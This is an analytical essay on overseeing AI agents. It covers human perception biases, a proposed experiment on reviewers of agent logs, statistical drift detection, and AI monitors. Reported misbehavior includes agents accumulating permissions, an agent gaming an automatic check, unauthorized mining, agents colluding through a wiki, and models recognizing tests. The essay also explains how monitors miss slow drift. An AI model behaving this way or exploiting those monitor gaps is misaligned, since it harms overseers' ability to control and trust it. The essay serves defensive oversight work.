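The word "agent-like" adds little to the premise. Most of the detection advantage for animals over vehicles disappeared when Hagen and Laeng swapped the objects, and logs contain no motion.

All of these experiments used pictures, user profiles or graphs, so applying their results to agents' logs is guesswork. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on overseeing AI has used artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

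### Whether training and motivation remove the difference

None of the slow-change experiments tested people whose job is to find slow changes, so evidence about such people has to come from studies of other kinds of error. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Participants judged whether each image of a white blood cell showed a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukemia. Blast cells made up half of the images at first and then a fifth.

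The professionals were right 80% of the time and the novices 68%, and the professionals' d′ was clearly higher. But when participants were told after each image whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells once these were rare, though the professionals' criterion shifted less. It shifted both for professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood samples a year and for those who reviewed fewer than 500.

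Training therefore helped people tell the cells apart and reduced the change in criterion without removing it. Trained overseers may similarly get better at spotting slow changes. But they have less to learn from, because a technologist can study thousands of cells classified by experts, and nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases in which agents' permissions slowly grew out of control. This is the least tested step in the argument.

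### Whether oversight depends on human noticing

Nobody could oversee a large group of agents by reading everything they do. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research organization Data & Society, describes five agents working together on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

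*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that humans can't approve every AI action. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, along with batch review and help from AI. If companies follow this advice, software will detect many failures first, and human detection biases will matter less.

People still have to decide what the software should look for. Passi and Singh give an example from a biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they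 reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form than the argument needs. A bias in what people notice would affect an automated system only if it also affected what they think to measure, and the perception experiments didn't test that. Someone who would never spot a slow rise in an AI's permissions by eye may still think to plot the total.

People may also get worse at noticing AI failures as they do more oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. They add that training agents on users' approvals could make this worse. Tired users would reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, and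 such plans would make the next approvals even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues base their evidence for the loss of skill largely on self-reports and on research into other uses of automation, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorize actions while a long plan is already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but only a study that followed the same overseers for months or years could show whether they get better or worse. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, oversight declines slowly and in a self-reinforcing way, and a company could easily miss it.

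### How much dangerous behavior is slow or spread out

The last premise requires only that some dangerous behavior has these features, and the rise in serious unauthorized messages during OpenAI's training run establishes that. It is harder to say how much of the danger takes this form, because incident records leave out whatever nobody noticed. Suppose overseers found 80 of 100 abrupt failures and 20 of 100 slow ones. The records would be identical if only 25 slow failures had occurred and overseers had found 80% of those too.

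Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because overseers get more chances to notice a slow problem. Someone with only a 2% chance of spotting a problem in each weekly review has a 41% chance of spotting it at least once in 26 weeks. This assumes the reviews are independent. If the reviewer's baseline shifts every week, later reviews add much less. The harm may also keep growing until someone notices the problem.

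### Errors that affect all rare events

Overseers could miss slow failures because people get worse at detecting occasional signals during a long watch, not because the failures are slow. In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth imitated the job with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, people's detection of the double jumps dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, called the vigilance decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

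Psychologists still disagree about whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity or raise their criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they flag something. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a substantial average loss of sensitivity. Critics answered that the two are hard to distinguish when false alarms are rare. Suppose a reviewer starts by flagging 80% of harmful cases and 0.5% of harmless ones, and later flags only 60% of the harmful ones. If only the criterion has changed, the false-alarm rate should have fallen to about 0.08%. In 200 harmless cases, the reviewer would be expected to raise one false alarm at the first rate and probably none at the second, so a small study could easily mistake a change in criterion for a loss of sensitivity.

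The vigilance decrement probably matters more for live displays than for logs. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the research in 1971, found no decline in detection when signals stayed visible. A line in a log stays there until someone reads it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes vigilance experiments from medical screening, in which the image remains visible until the expert moves on. Reviewing logs is more like medical screening than like a vigilance experiment.

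Screeners often miss things because they are rare, an effect called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a larger difference in a game about spotting illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

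*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these rates reflect everything that makes the jobs difficult, not only the rarity of targets. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

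Drifting attention would make overseers miss abrupt events as well as slow ones. But if they see fewer slow failures than abrupt ones, rarity alone would make them miss a larger share of the slow ones. An investigator who did not control for rarity would wrongly conclude that people are worse at detecting slow change.

Companies could try to counter the effect by planting known errors in agents' work and telling reviewers which ones they missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested a similar method and found that it helped, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the ones people later had to find. A company that planted only crude, sudden errors might therefore do little to help its reviewers detect gradual ones.

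### Trusting an agent that is usually right

Reviewers may also stop checking carefully because an automated system has been reliable, a tendency called automation complacency. If an agent makes one error in 10,000 actions, someone who checks 200 actions a day has about one error to find every ten weeks. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says he expects people's attention to fade when they find nothing wrong day after day. Passi and Singh similarly argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

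Harm can fall even when oversight gets harder. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its reviewer, now complacent, misses 60% of errors instead of 20%. In 10,000 actions, the number of missed errors falls from 100 to 30. Total harm therefore falls unless the remaining errors are, on average, more than about three times as harmful. They might be, if the agent still fails mainly in unusual and difficult situations.

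Complacency would make overseers miss more failures of every kind after an agent has behaved well for a long time. This could look like a specific tendency to miss slow failures if those tend to come from trusted agents that have been running for a long time.

### When rarity makes people see more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the researchers reduced the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. These students started calling dots blue that they had previously said were not blue. In other experiments, people saw more threat in neutral faces when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical proposals became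 rare.

The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer. It also persisted when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent.

Overseers whose agents become better behaved might therefore start to flag trivial matters. In another experiment, Levari and colleagues instead increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. If the same thing happens in oversight, ambiguous misbehavior will seem more acceptable as clear misbehavior becomes more common, which is more worrying than flagging trivial matters. The experiment is better evidence for a shifting standard than Gino and Bazerman's discredited study, although it concerned the color of dots and had only 22 participants.

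The change doesn't seem to have to be gradual for this effect to occur. When blue dots became rare, students' standards changed about as much whether the decline was gradual or sudden. The experiment with increasing blue dots did not include a sudden increase.

Feedback helps explain why rarity sometimes leads to misses and sometimes to false alarms. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, 106 people searched for a letter T among Ls and learned after each display whether they were right. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Another 98 people did the task without feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on how many Ts they missed, but it led them to raise more false alarms.

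Overseers find out about their false alarms but often not about their misses. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people become reluctant to report rare targets because feedback shows them that most of their errors are false alarms. If so, overseers should tend to miss failures, and more so the longer they do the job.

### Misses that do not need a bias

Even a perfectly attentive overseer will miss a rise in an agent's permissions if nobody records the total. Passi and Singh observe that companies can often add an approval button more easily than they can build a usable account of what an agent has done. They also argue that the market rewards agents that finish tasks smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect.

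Thorough checking can also remove the reason for using an agent. In Hall's example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes, and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank would be under pressure to verify less, and Hall expects companies to be tempted to remove the reviewers entirely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says more generally that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the autonomy that makes agents valuable.

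This pressure probably affects slow and scattered failures most, because finding them requires comparing many records over a long time. People would notice a sudden deletion of 48,000 files without that work. Companies could therefore underweight slow failures even if every overseer were equally good at detecting slow and sudden ones.

### Whether people neglect whole classes of risk

Researchers and governments may also neglect gradual AI risks when they decide what to work on. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest this could happen if developers preparing for a launch deal with the harms that come to mind most easily and set safety goals too narrow to cover the rest. They suggest it could also happen if one type of mishap dominates the news and people treat it as typical of AI problems in general. Roy-Stang and Davies don't measure either effect, and both depend on which stories people have heard.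 People may overestimate the risk of a sudden takeover after seeing a film about killer robots, or underestimate it if they remember only biased hiring software.

Vinding argues in *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios* that people may overrate scenarios in which a single AI system rapidly improves itself and takes over. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who proposed that early humans lived in egalitarian groups that joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. People may therefore have evolved to watch for individuals who are gaining power. Vinding also cites a cultural bias described by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who says Westerners tend to credit inventions to lone geniuses, although most innovation comes from many people making small improvements. Someone with this bias may too readily imagine a single AI system gaining power through its own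 inventions.

Vinding says that these biases are a reason to be somewhat more skeptical of such scenarios, not to dismiss them. The argument can't support much more than that. Resnick's students looked for leaders in traffic jams and ant colonies, which is some evidence that people expect central control. There is less reason to believe that people have a specialized instinct for spotting upstarts, and the problems with the animal experiments show how easily researchers can mistake something else for an evolved specialization. Even if the instinct exists, a capable AI system that seeks power might be the kind of danger it is useful for spotting.

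His argument fits the claim about oversight because in both, people pay too much attention to individual agents and too little to systems. But people could intuitively overestimate the danger from one powerful AI without being better at detecting one kind of harm in a log than another.

Surveys that rank risks can't settle whether people neglect gradual ones. American Banker reports that the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to defer to a system's output, came first at 34%, followed by misaligned incentives at 27%, a skills gap at 21% and "shadow AI" at 17%. So bankers can recognize an undramatic risk when it is listed. But none of the four answers was a sudden catastrophe, so the survey doesn't show how they would rank undramatic risks against sudden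 ones.

Even a ranking that included both wouldn't show whether people neglect one of them, because nobody knows the correct order. People who put gradual loss of control near the bottom might be neglecting it, or they might have good reasons to think it unlikely. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing two dangers with the same probability and the same total harm, one sudden and one spread over ten years, and asking people to divide a budget between them. If people gave much more to the sudden one, researchers would still have to check whether those people had a good reason, such as expecting to have time to deal with the slow one later.

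### An experiment on overseers

Researchers could test the main claim directly by asking people to review agents' logs in which the harm is always the same but its pattern varies. In each harmful case, agents would copy 1,023 customer records without permission, in ten steps. The researchers would vary three features:

- **Speed.** The ten steps take place within an hour, or once a week for ten weeks.
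- **Concentration.** One agent takes all ten steps, or ten agents take one each.
- **Growth.** Each step copies about 102 records, or the number doubles each time from 1 to 512.

Combining these gives eight types of case. Each type also needs harmless examples, in which agents copy the same number of records in the same pattern but have permission recorded elsewhere in the log. The researchers would need these to calculate d′ and the criterion for each type. They would also need to make all eight types equally common, so that the low-prevalence effect is not mistaken for a bias against one of them. A program that uses all the information in the logs could test whether each type is equally detectable in principle.

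Each reviewer might judge 20 harmful and 80 harmless cases of each type, or 800 in total. At a minute per case, that would take about 13 hours, spread over several days. If reviewers typically caught 80% of harmful cases and flagged 20% of harmless ones, 24 reviewers would be enough to measure the average difference in d′ between two types to within about 0.1, ignoring differences between reviewers. Half the reviewers should be people who oversee agents for a living, to test whether the difference persists among trained people.

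The researchers could then change the conditions to separate the rival explanations:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Bias against slow, spread-out or growing harm | Lower d′ for those types, even when all types are equally common |
| Low-prevalence effect | A higher criterion for every type when harmful cases become rarer and reviewers get feedback |
| Vigilance decrement | More misses of every type late in a session |
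| Automation complacency | More misses of every type after a long run of harmless cases |
| Missing instruments | Differences between types shrink when reviewers also get totals and comparisons between agents |
| Commercial pressure | Reviewers flag fewer cases when their pay rewards speed, and more when it penalizes misses |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, reviewers might have a lower d′ for slow theft but do much better with a chart of the total, which would confirm the bias and show that it is easy to correct. To test whether the bias is specific to agents, the researchers could present the same numbers as boiler readings. If reviewers missed slow changes in the boilers just as often, a general limit on attention or memory would explain the result better than a specialized system for monitoring living things.

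The experiment should also record when reviewers notice. If the same number of records is stolen at each of ten steps, a reviewer who stops the theft after the fifth step prevents half of the harm. If the number starts at one and doubles at each step, only 31 records are gone after the fifth step, and a reviewer who stops the theft after the ninth still prevents about half of the harm. Missing the early steps of a growing theft may therefore do less damage than the number of missed steps suggests, provided that someone notices before the end.

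The main weakness is that reviewers read ten weeks of logs in one minute with all the evidence in view, while an overseer sees one week at a time and has to remember the rest. The researchers should run a second version in which reviewers receive one log a week for ten weeks during their normal work. If reviewers caught fast and slow theft equally well in the short version but missed the slow theft in the long one, the difficulty would be remembering earlier weeks, and keeping those weeks' figures on the page might be enough to fix it.

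## Instruments that make slow, spread-out and growing processes visible

An overseer who sees one week of an agent's behavior at a time has to remember the other weeks unless the company keeps records of them. One pilot participant in the slow-change experiments memorized the start of each film and compared it with the end. A computer can use stored records to make that kind of comparison for every agent every day, and it doesn't get worse over the hours as a person on a long watch does. People still have to choose what to measure, what to compare it with, and how big a difference should trigger an alarm.

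### Adding up small deviations

The simplest alarm goes off when a single measurement is far from normal. Suppose an agent opens a customer database about 50 times a day on average (the mean, μ), with a standard deviation (σ) of 5. A common rule raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three σ from the mean (here, above 65 or below 35). The rule would catch a jump to 90 immediately. But if the agent's average rises to 55, only about one day in 44 will trigger the alarm, because the rule uses only that day's count and not the slightly high days before it.

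In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the deviations, now known as a cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

Here x_t is the measurement on day t, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when the total, S_t, exceeds the limit h. While behavior is normal, the allowance keeps pulling the total back toward zero. If the average rises by more than kσ, the total tends to climb until it passes h. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects decreases.

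*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect quickly. It gives an example with 15 random numbers, in which the mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh. None of the 15 crosses the three-σ line. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the cumulative sum raises an alarm at the twelfth:

| Observation | Value | Distance from the mean, in σ | Cumulative sum |
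|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The same chapter calculates how many observations each method needs on average before it raises an alarm:

| Size of the shift | Three-σ threshold | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
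| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a one-σ shift about four times as fast as the threshold and raises fewer false alarms. The threshold is slightly faster for a very large shift, so factories often use both. An international standard, *Control charts* (ISO 7870-4), explains how to construct cumulative sums and choose their limits. Mathematicians later proved that if one knows how the measurements behave before and after a change, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites this work.

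An AI agent is less predictable than a machine that makes bolts. The averages in the table assume each day's variation is independent of the day before, but a busy fortnight can raise an agent's counts for ten working days. They also assume the company knows the true mean. An estimate from 16 days of data is typically off by a quarter of σ. If the true mean is that much higher than the estimate, the cumulative sum will raise a false alarm about every 140 days instead of every 465.

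Drift alarms performed poorly in an early test on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had 18 long dialogues with a planned drift and 12 without one. The cumulative sum caught 6 of the 18 drifts in one model and 1 in the other. A threshold rule that used a different measure caught 11 and 16, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

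Part of the problem was a setting that kept the cumulative sum from raising an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. When the researchers removed this restriction and ran the cumulative sum on simulated data, it caught a small shift within three turns in 45% of cases and a larger shift in nearly all cases. A company should therefore test its alarms on data containing known changes before relying on them.

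### Baselines that update themselves

A company whose agents take on new work will eventually need a newer baseline than January's figures. A tempting solution is to update the baseline automatically, for example by moving it 5% of the way toward each day's measurement.

Suppose the agents' average behavior drifts by 0.01σ a day. At first the baseline falls behind. But as the gap widens, 5% of it becomes a bigger step, until the baseline moves as fast as the behavior:

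0.05 × gap = 0.01σ, so gap = 0.2σ

The gap then stays at 0.2σ however long the drift continues. Because this is below the 0.5σ allowance, the cumulative sum keeps falling back toward zero. It would raise an alarm roughly every 200 days, and an overseer could easily mistake each alarm for a false one. After a year, the agents' behavior has moved by 3.65σ.

With a fixed baseline, the allowance absorbs the drift for the first 50 days. After that the excess builds up, and even without random variation the total passes 5 on day 82, when behavior has moved by only 0.82σ. Random variation would usually trigger the alarm earlier.

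In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in simulations that fixed baselines raise alarms when agents legitimately learn from their surroundings, so monitors of such agents need baselines that adapt. But they also showed, both in simulations and mathematically, that adaptive baselines miss agents whose behavior changes slowly enough. They conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

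If they are right, a better formula won't solve the problem, but information from outside the measurements can. For example, a manager may know that an agent opens the database more often because the company has twice as many customers. The company could keep two baselines, one that adapts so it can catch sudden changes, and one that changes only when a named person approves the new level. The chart should also keep showing the original level, so that anyone approving a small increase can see the total increase since January.

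The company could also give its agents the same 200 standard tasks every month, so that changes in the agents' work couldn't explain a difference between the January and December results. However, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the most advanced models are getting better at recognizing tests and adjusting their behavior. The results would therefore mean less if an agent could tell the standard tasks from its ordinary work.

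Even a correct alarm shows only that something changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can shift a deployed model's behavior, including new users, different prompts, changes in the documents or tools it uses, and updates to the model. A dated record of these changes makes an alarm much easier to interpret. If behavior changes suddenly on the day of a model update, the update is a likely cause.

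### Pooling many agents

Some changes are too small to see in any one agent. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's second message board, each shift by 0.1σ. For a single agent, the cumulative sum would take about 350 days on average to raise an alarm, and even without a shift it would raise a false alarm every 465 days on average.

Averaging the agents makes the shift much clearer, because random differences between them partly cancel out. If the agents vary independently, the shift in the average, measured in standard deviations of that average, is:

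z = 0.1 × √1,200 ≈ 3.5

This is enough to cross a three-σ line in a single day. But agents seldom vary independently. They may run on the same model and the same servers, so they tend to have unusual days together, and *Many Steps into One* cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two of n agents is ρ, then:

z = 0.1 / √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With ρ at 0.01, z falls to about 1.0. Detecting a correlation this small between two particular agents would take about 40,000 days of data, yet a correlation of this size removes most of the benefit of pooling. A company can avoid the mistake by measuring how much the average has varied in the past instead of calculating its variation as if the agents were independent. In this example, the average varies 3.6 times as much as independence would imply.

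Collecting more days of data would help detect the shift. The pooled average has moved by about one of its own standard deviations, and a cumulative sum detects a shift of that size in about ten days if the shared variation is independent from one day to the next. Adding agents would not help, because z can't exceed 1.0 at this correlation even with a million of them.

Pooling works best when nearly all the agents change. If only three of the 1,200 shift, by 3σ each, the average moves by 0.0075σ, and z is about 0.26 even if the agents are independent. A threshold on each agent's own record would usually catch those three within a few days, so the company needs both methods.

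Neither method detects two agents that always open a database on the same days, because their individual totals and the overall average can both stay normal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting the methods of market regulators, who look for suspicious patterns across many traders. Software could check prices, bids or the use of shared resources for implausibly stable patterns, and separately check agents' messages and what they write to memory. For the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied, this would mean comparing prices with the competitive level instead of searching the agents' plans for signs of collusion. In a real market, unlike in a simulation, someone would have to estimate the competitive price.

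### Growth charts and inventories

People who work through the doublings of a growing quantity make better forecasts, and a logarithmic chart can save them some of that work. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 500 to 1,000. Growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means the percentage is rising.

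In the earlier example of copies that double every three days, there were 32 copies on day 15 and 1,024 on day 30. On an ordinary chart scaled to fit 1,024 copies, the line reaches only 3% of the chart's height by day 15 and looks almost flat until then. On a logarithmic chart, it reaches half the height by day 15.

The report can also state the doubling time. If there were N₁ copies at first and N₂ after t days, then:

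T = t / log₂(N₂/N₁)

Suppose a search finds 40 copies on Monday and 100 on Friday. The doubling time is 4 / log₂(2.5), or about three days. If the security team can cope with at most 1,000 copies, it has 3 × log₂(10), or about ten days, before the count reaches that limit.

Doubling times are unreliable when the numbers are small. An increase from two copies to three in four days gives a doubling time of 6.8 days, but if the second search missed one copy, the true figure is four days. More thorough searching can also look like growth. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, so it omits the step from no unauthorized copies to one, which may be the most important step. It also makes an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 look no bigger than an increase from 1 to 2, so the chart should print the actual numbers beside the line.

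These calculations depend on an accurate count. An inventory lists everything that exists at a given moment, such as all running copies, permissions or processors in use. It is most useful alongside an independent record of what should exist. If a company pays for 10,000 hours of processor time and its approved jobs account for 9,400, the other 600 need an explanation. This kind of comparison might have exposed ROME's cryptocurrency mining even if there had been no suspicious network traffic, as long as the company didn't count the mining as part of the training job.

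An inventory of permissions should list what each one allows and when an agent last used it. Managers can then easily reduce accumulation by revoking permissions that no agent has used for three months, which is unlikely to interrupt anyone's work.

No search is likely to find every copy of an AI, but two independent searches can show roughly how many are missing. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one search finds 40 copies and another finds 30, with 20 copies appearing in both. The second search found half of the first search's 40. If it also found half of all the copies, there are 60 in total. The two searches together found 50, so about ten are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches overlook the same places. For example, two searches of a company's own servers could find exactly the same copies and both miss one running elsewhere.

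### Yes-or-no charts

How a company displays its figures also affects how serious they look. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed some people a chart of winter temperatures in an invented town and others a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). With an effect of this size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

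*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research team's own account, reports that people who saw the lake data even thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did. In another experiment with about 400 participants, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

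Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", since both charts represent the same amount of warming. That is a fair reply to the charge of inventing a trend, but a chart that makes people see a sudden shift where there was none still misleads them about the pace of change. Higher ratings also don't show that people became better at telling real trends from random variation. In signal detection terms, the yes-or-no chart might only have lowered their criterion.

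A company could use the same format for its agents, with one square for each week and a color to show whether the agents held more permissions than allowed. The totals in the earlier example were 114, 124, 130, 132 and 130. The choice of limit determines what the manager sees:

| Limit | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Under | Over | Over | Over | Over |
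| 131 | Under | Under | Under | Over | Under |
| 140 | Under | Under | Under | Under | Under |

With a limit of 120, there seems to be a sudden and lasting problem. With 131, there seems to be a brief lapse, and with 140, no problem. A chart with the limit of 120 also looks the same whether the agents hold 121 permissions or 1,000. The company should choose the limit before it sees the data, for reasons it can defend, and print the total next to each square.

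### Reading many records together

Counting permissions or copies works only if someone already knows what to count, but AI models can also search large collections of records for patterns that nobody expected. An early example is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can color by size or growth rate.

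Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented transcripts whose topics they knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, while a person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours.

In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. The Rome bots also looked harmless one at a time.

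Clio also helped Anthropic check its safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues compared how worrying each group of conversations looked with how often the filters had flagged it. They found that the filters wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a kind of behavior is absent and isn't useful for finding rare events. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that, to protect privacy, the standard version removes small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic turns this restriction off for safety investigations, but three colluding agents could still go unnoticed in a much larger group of agents doing similar work.

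Similar methods work on agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to find out whether some secretly shared an operator. It looked for identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves. It found at least one of these signals for 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. In the largest case, 136 differently named agents posted the same piece of code 2,411 times.

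An agent that replies to itself might have no connection with any other, so the 13.7% figure does not estimate how many agents were coordinating. Only 20 agents showed three or more signals. The study also found 160 pairs of agents that were active at similar times, but 27,270 agents make about 372 million possible pairs. If chance alone made one pair in two million look that similar, it would produce about 186 matches.

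Names are a poor way to count agents because one operator can use any number of names. A company can give each of its own agents a permanent identifier and record who operates it and which agent, if any, started it. An overseer could then count operators instead of names and trace a group of agents back to its source. These records would not identify agents from outside the company.

### When the analysis itself goes wrong

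An analysis of many records can produce a false result that looks very convincing. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) studied an incident in which thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. An earlier investigation had quoted many of their messages, which were already good evidence that the agents were cooperating, and Murtuza wanted to measure how much.

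One test counted how often different agents edited the same page at about the same time, then compared that count with the counts produced by randomly shuffling the agents' names. The first version appeared to show strong evidence of coordination, with p of about 0.0005. But the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore involved different agents, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. The test would have indicated coordination in any set of records. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of matches exactly equaled the number of pairs.

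The corrected test showed the opposite pattern. Edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent. The agents' messages showed that they were cooperating, so the timing of edits was a poor measure of this kind of cooperation.

Other mistakes hid real behavior. One file listed pages with a prefix that another file left out, so the program matched none of the 5,217 deletion events to the pages' histories. After a correction, it matched 3,969. A search for messages used words such as "communicate" and "reply" and found only 33. The agents wrote words such as "relay" and "cohort", and a search that included their vocabulary found 4,320, almost a third of all the edits. A chart showing the original zeros and the 33 messages would have looked normal but badly misled an overseer.

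Companies can catch many of these errors by planting records whose correct classification they already know. If a program reports no deletions in a sample that contains ten, it is faulty. Companies should also test the program on records where the agents worked separately, to see whether it reports coordination that didn't happen.

Outsiders can sometimes supply evidence that a company's own records lack. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected transcripts that users had posted online and identified incidents in them. Only a small fraction of those incidents were in the AI Incident Database. The paper argues that such transcripts can't give reliable totals but can reveal changes over time. However, reports may also rise because more people use AI or because a news story encourages them to post. If reports and use both double, the behavior may be no more common than before.

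### What AI monitors can see

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how companies that build advanced AI also use AI monitors, with human reviewers judging what the monitors flag. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that such monitors are now the main way AI companies oversee the agents they use internally. They propose that independent evaluators test specific claims about the monitors, including the claim that they cover every place where agents run. OpenAI's monitors would have failed this coverage test before the Hugging Face incident, because the company had not run them on the ExploitGym evaluation.

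A monitor that reads one transcript at a time has the same problem as the people who judged Twitter accounts one by one. One remedy is to have the monitor extract a few facts from each transcript, such as which files the agent opened and when, and have other software compare those facts across transcripts. Hugging Face found its intruders by correlating signals in this way.

Monitors may also share people's blind spots. Developers often train monitors on examples that people have labeled, and if those people noticed only sudden failures, the monitors may learn to ignore slow ones. To check this, researchers would need to test monitors on fast and slow cases that are equally harmful.

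Adding a second monitor helps less if both make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, 4% of harmful cases will get past both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, 12% will. Errors could easily be that correlated in two monitors built from the same model, so a company might get better results by combining a model with a simple count of permissions than by adding another model.

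A measurement can also stay the same while the reasons behind it change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always approves 73% of credit applications but starts to approve them for different reasons. A chart of the approval rate would not show this change. *Recursive Governance* suggests also tracking changes in the reasons the agent writes down, but warns that these written reasons don't necessarily reveal how it made the decision.

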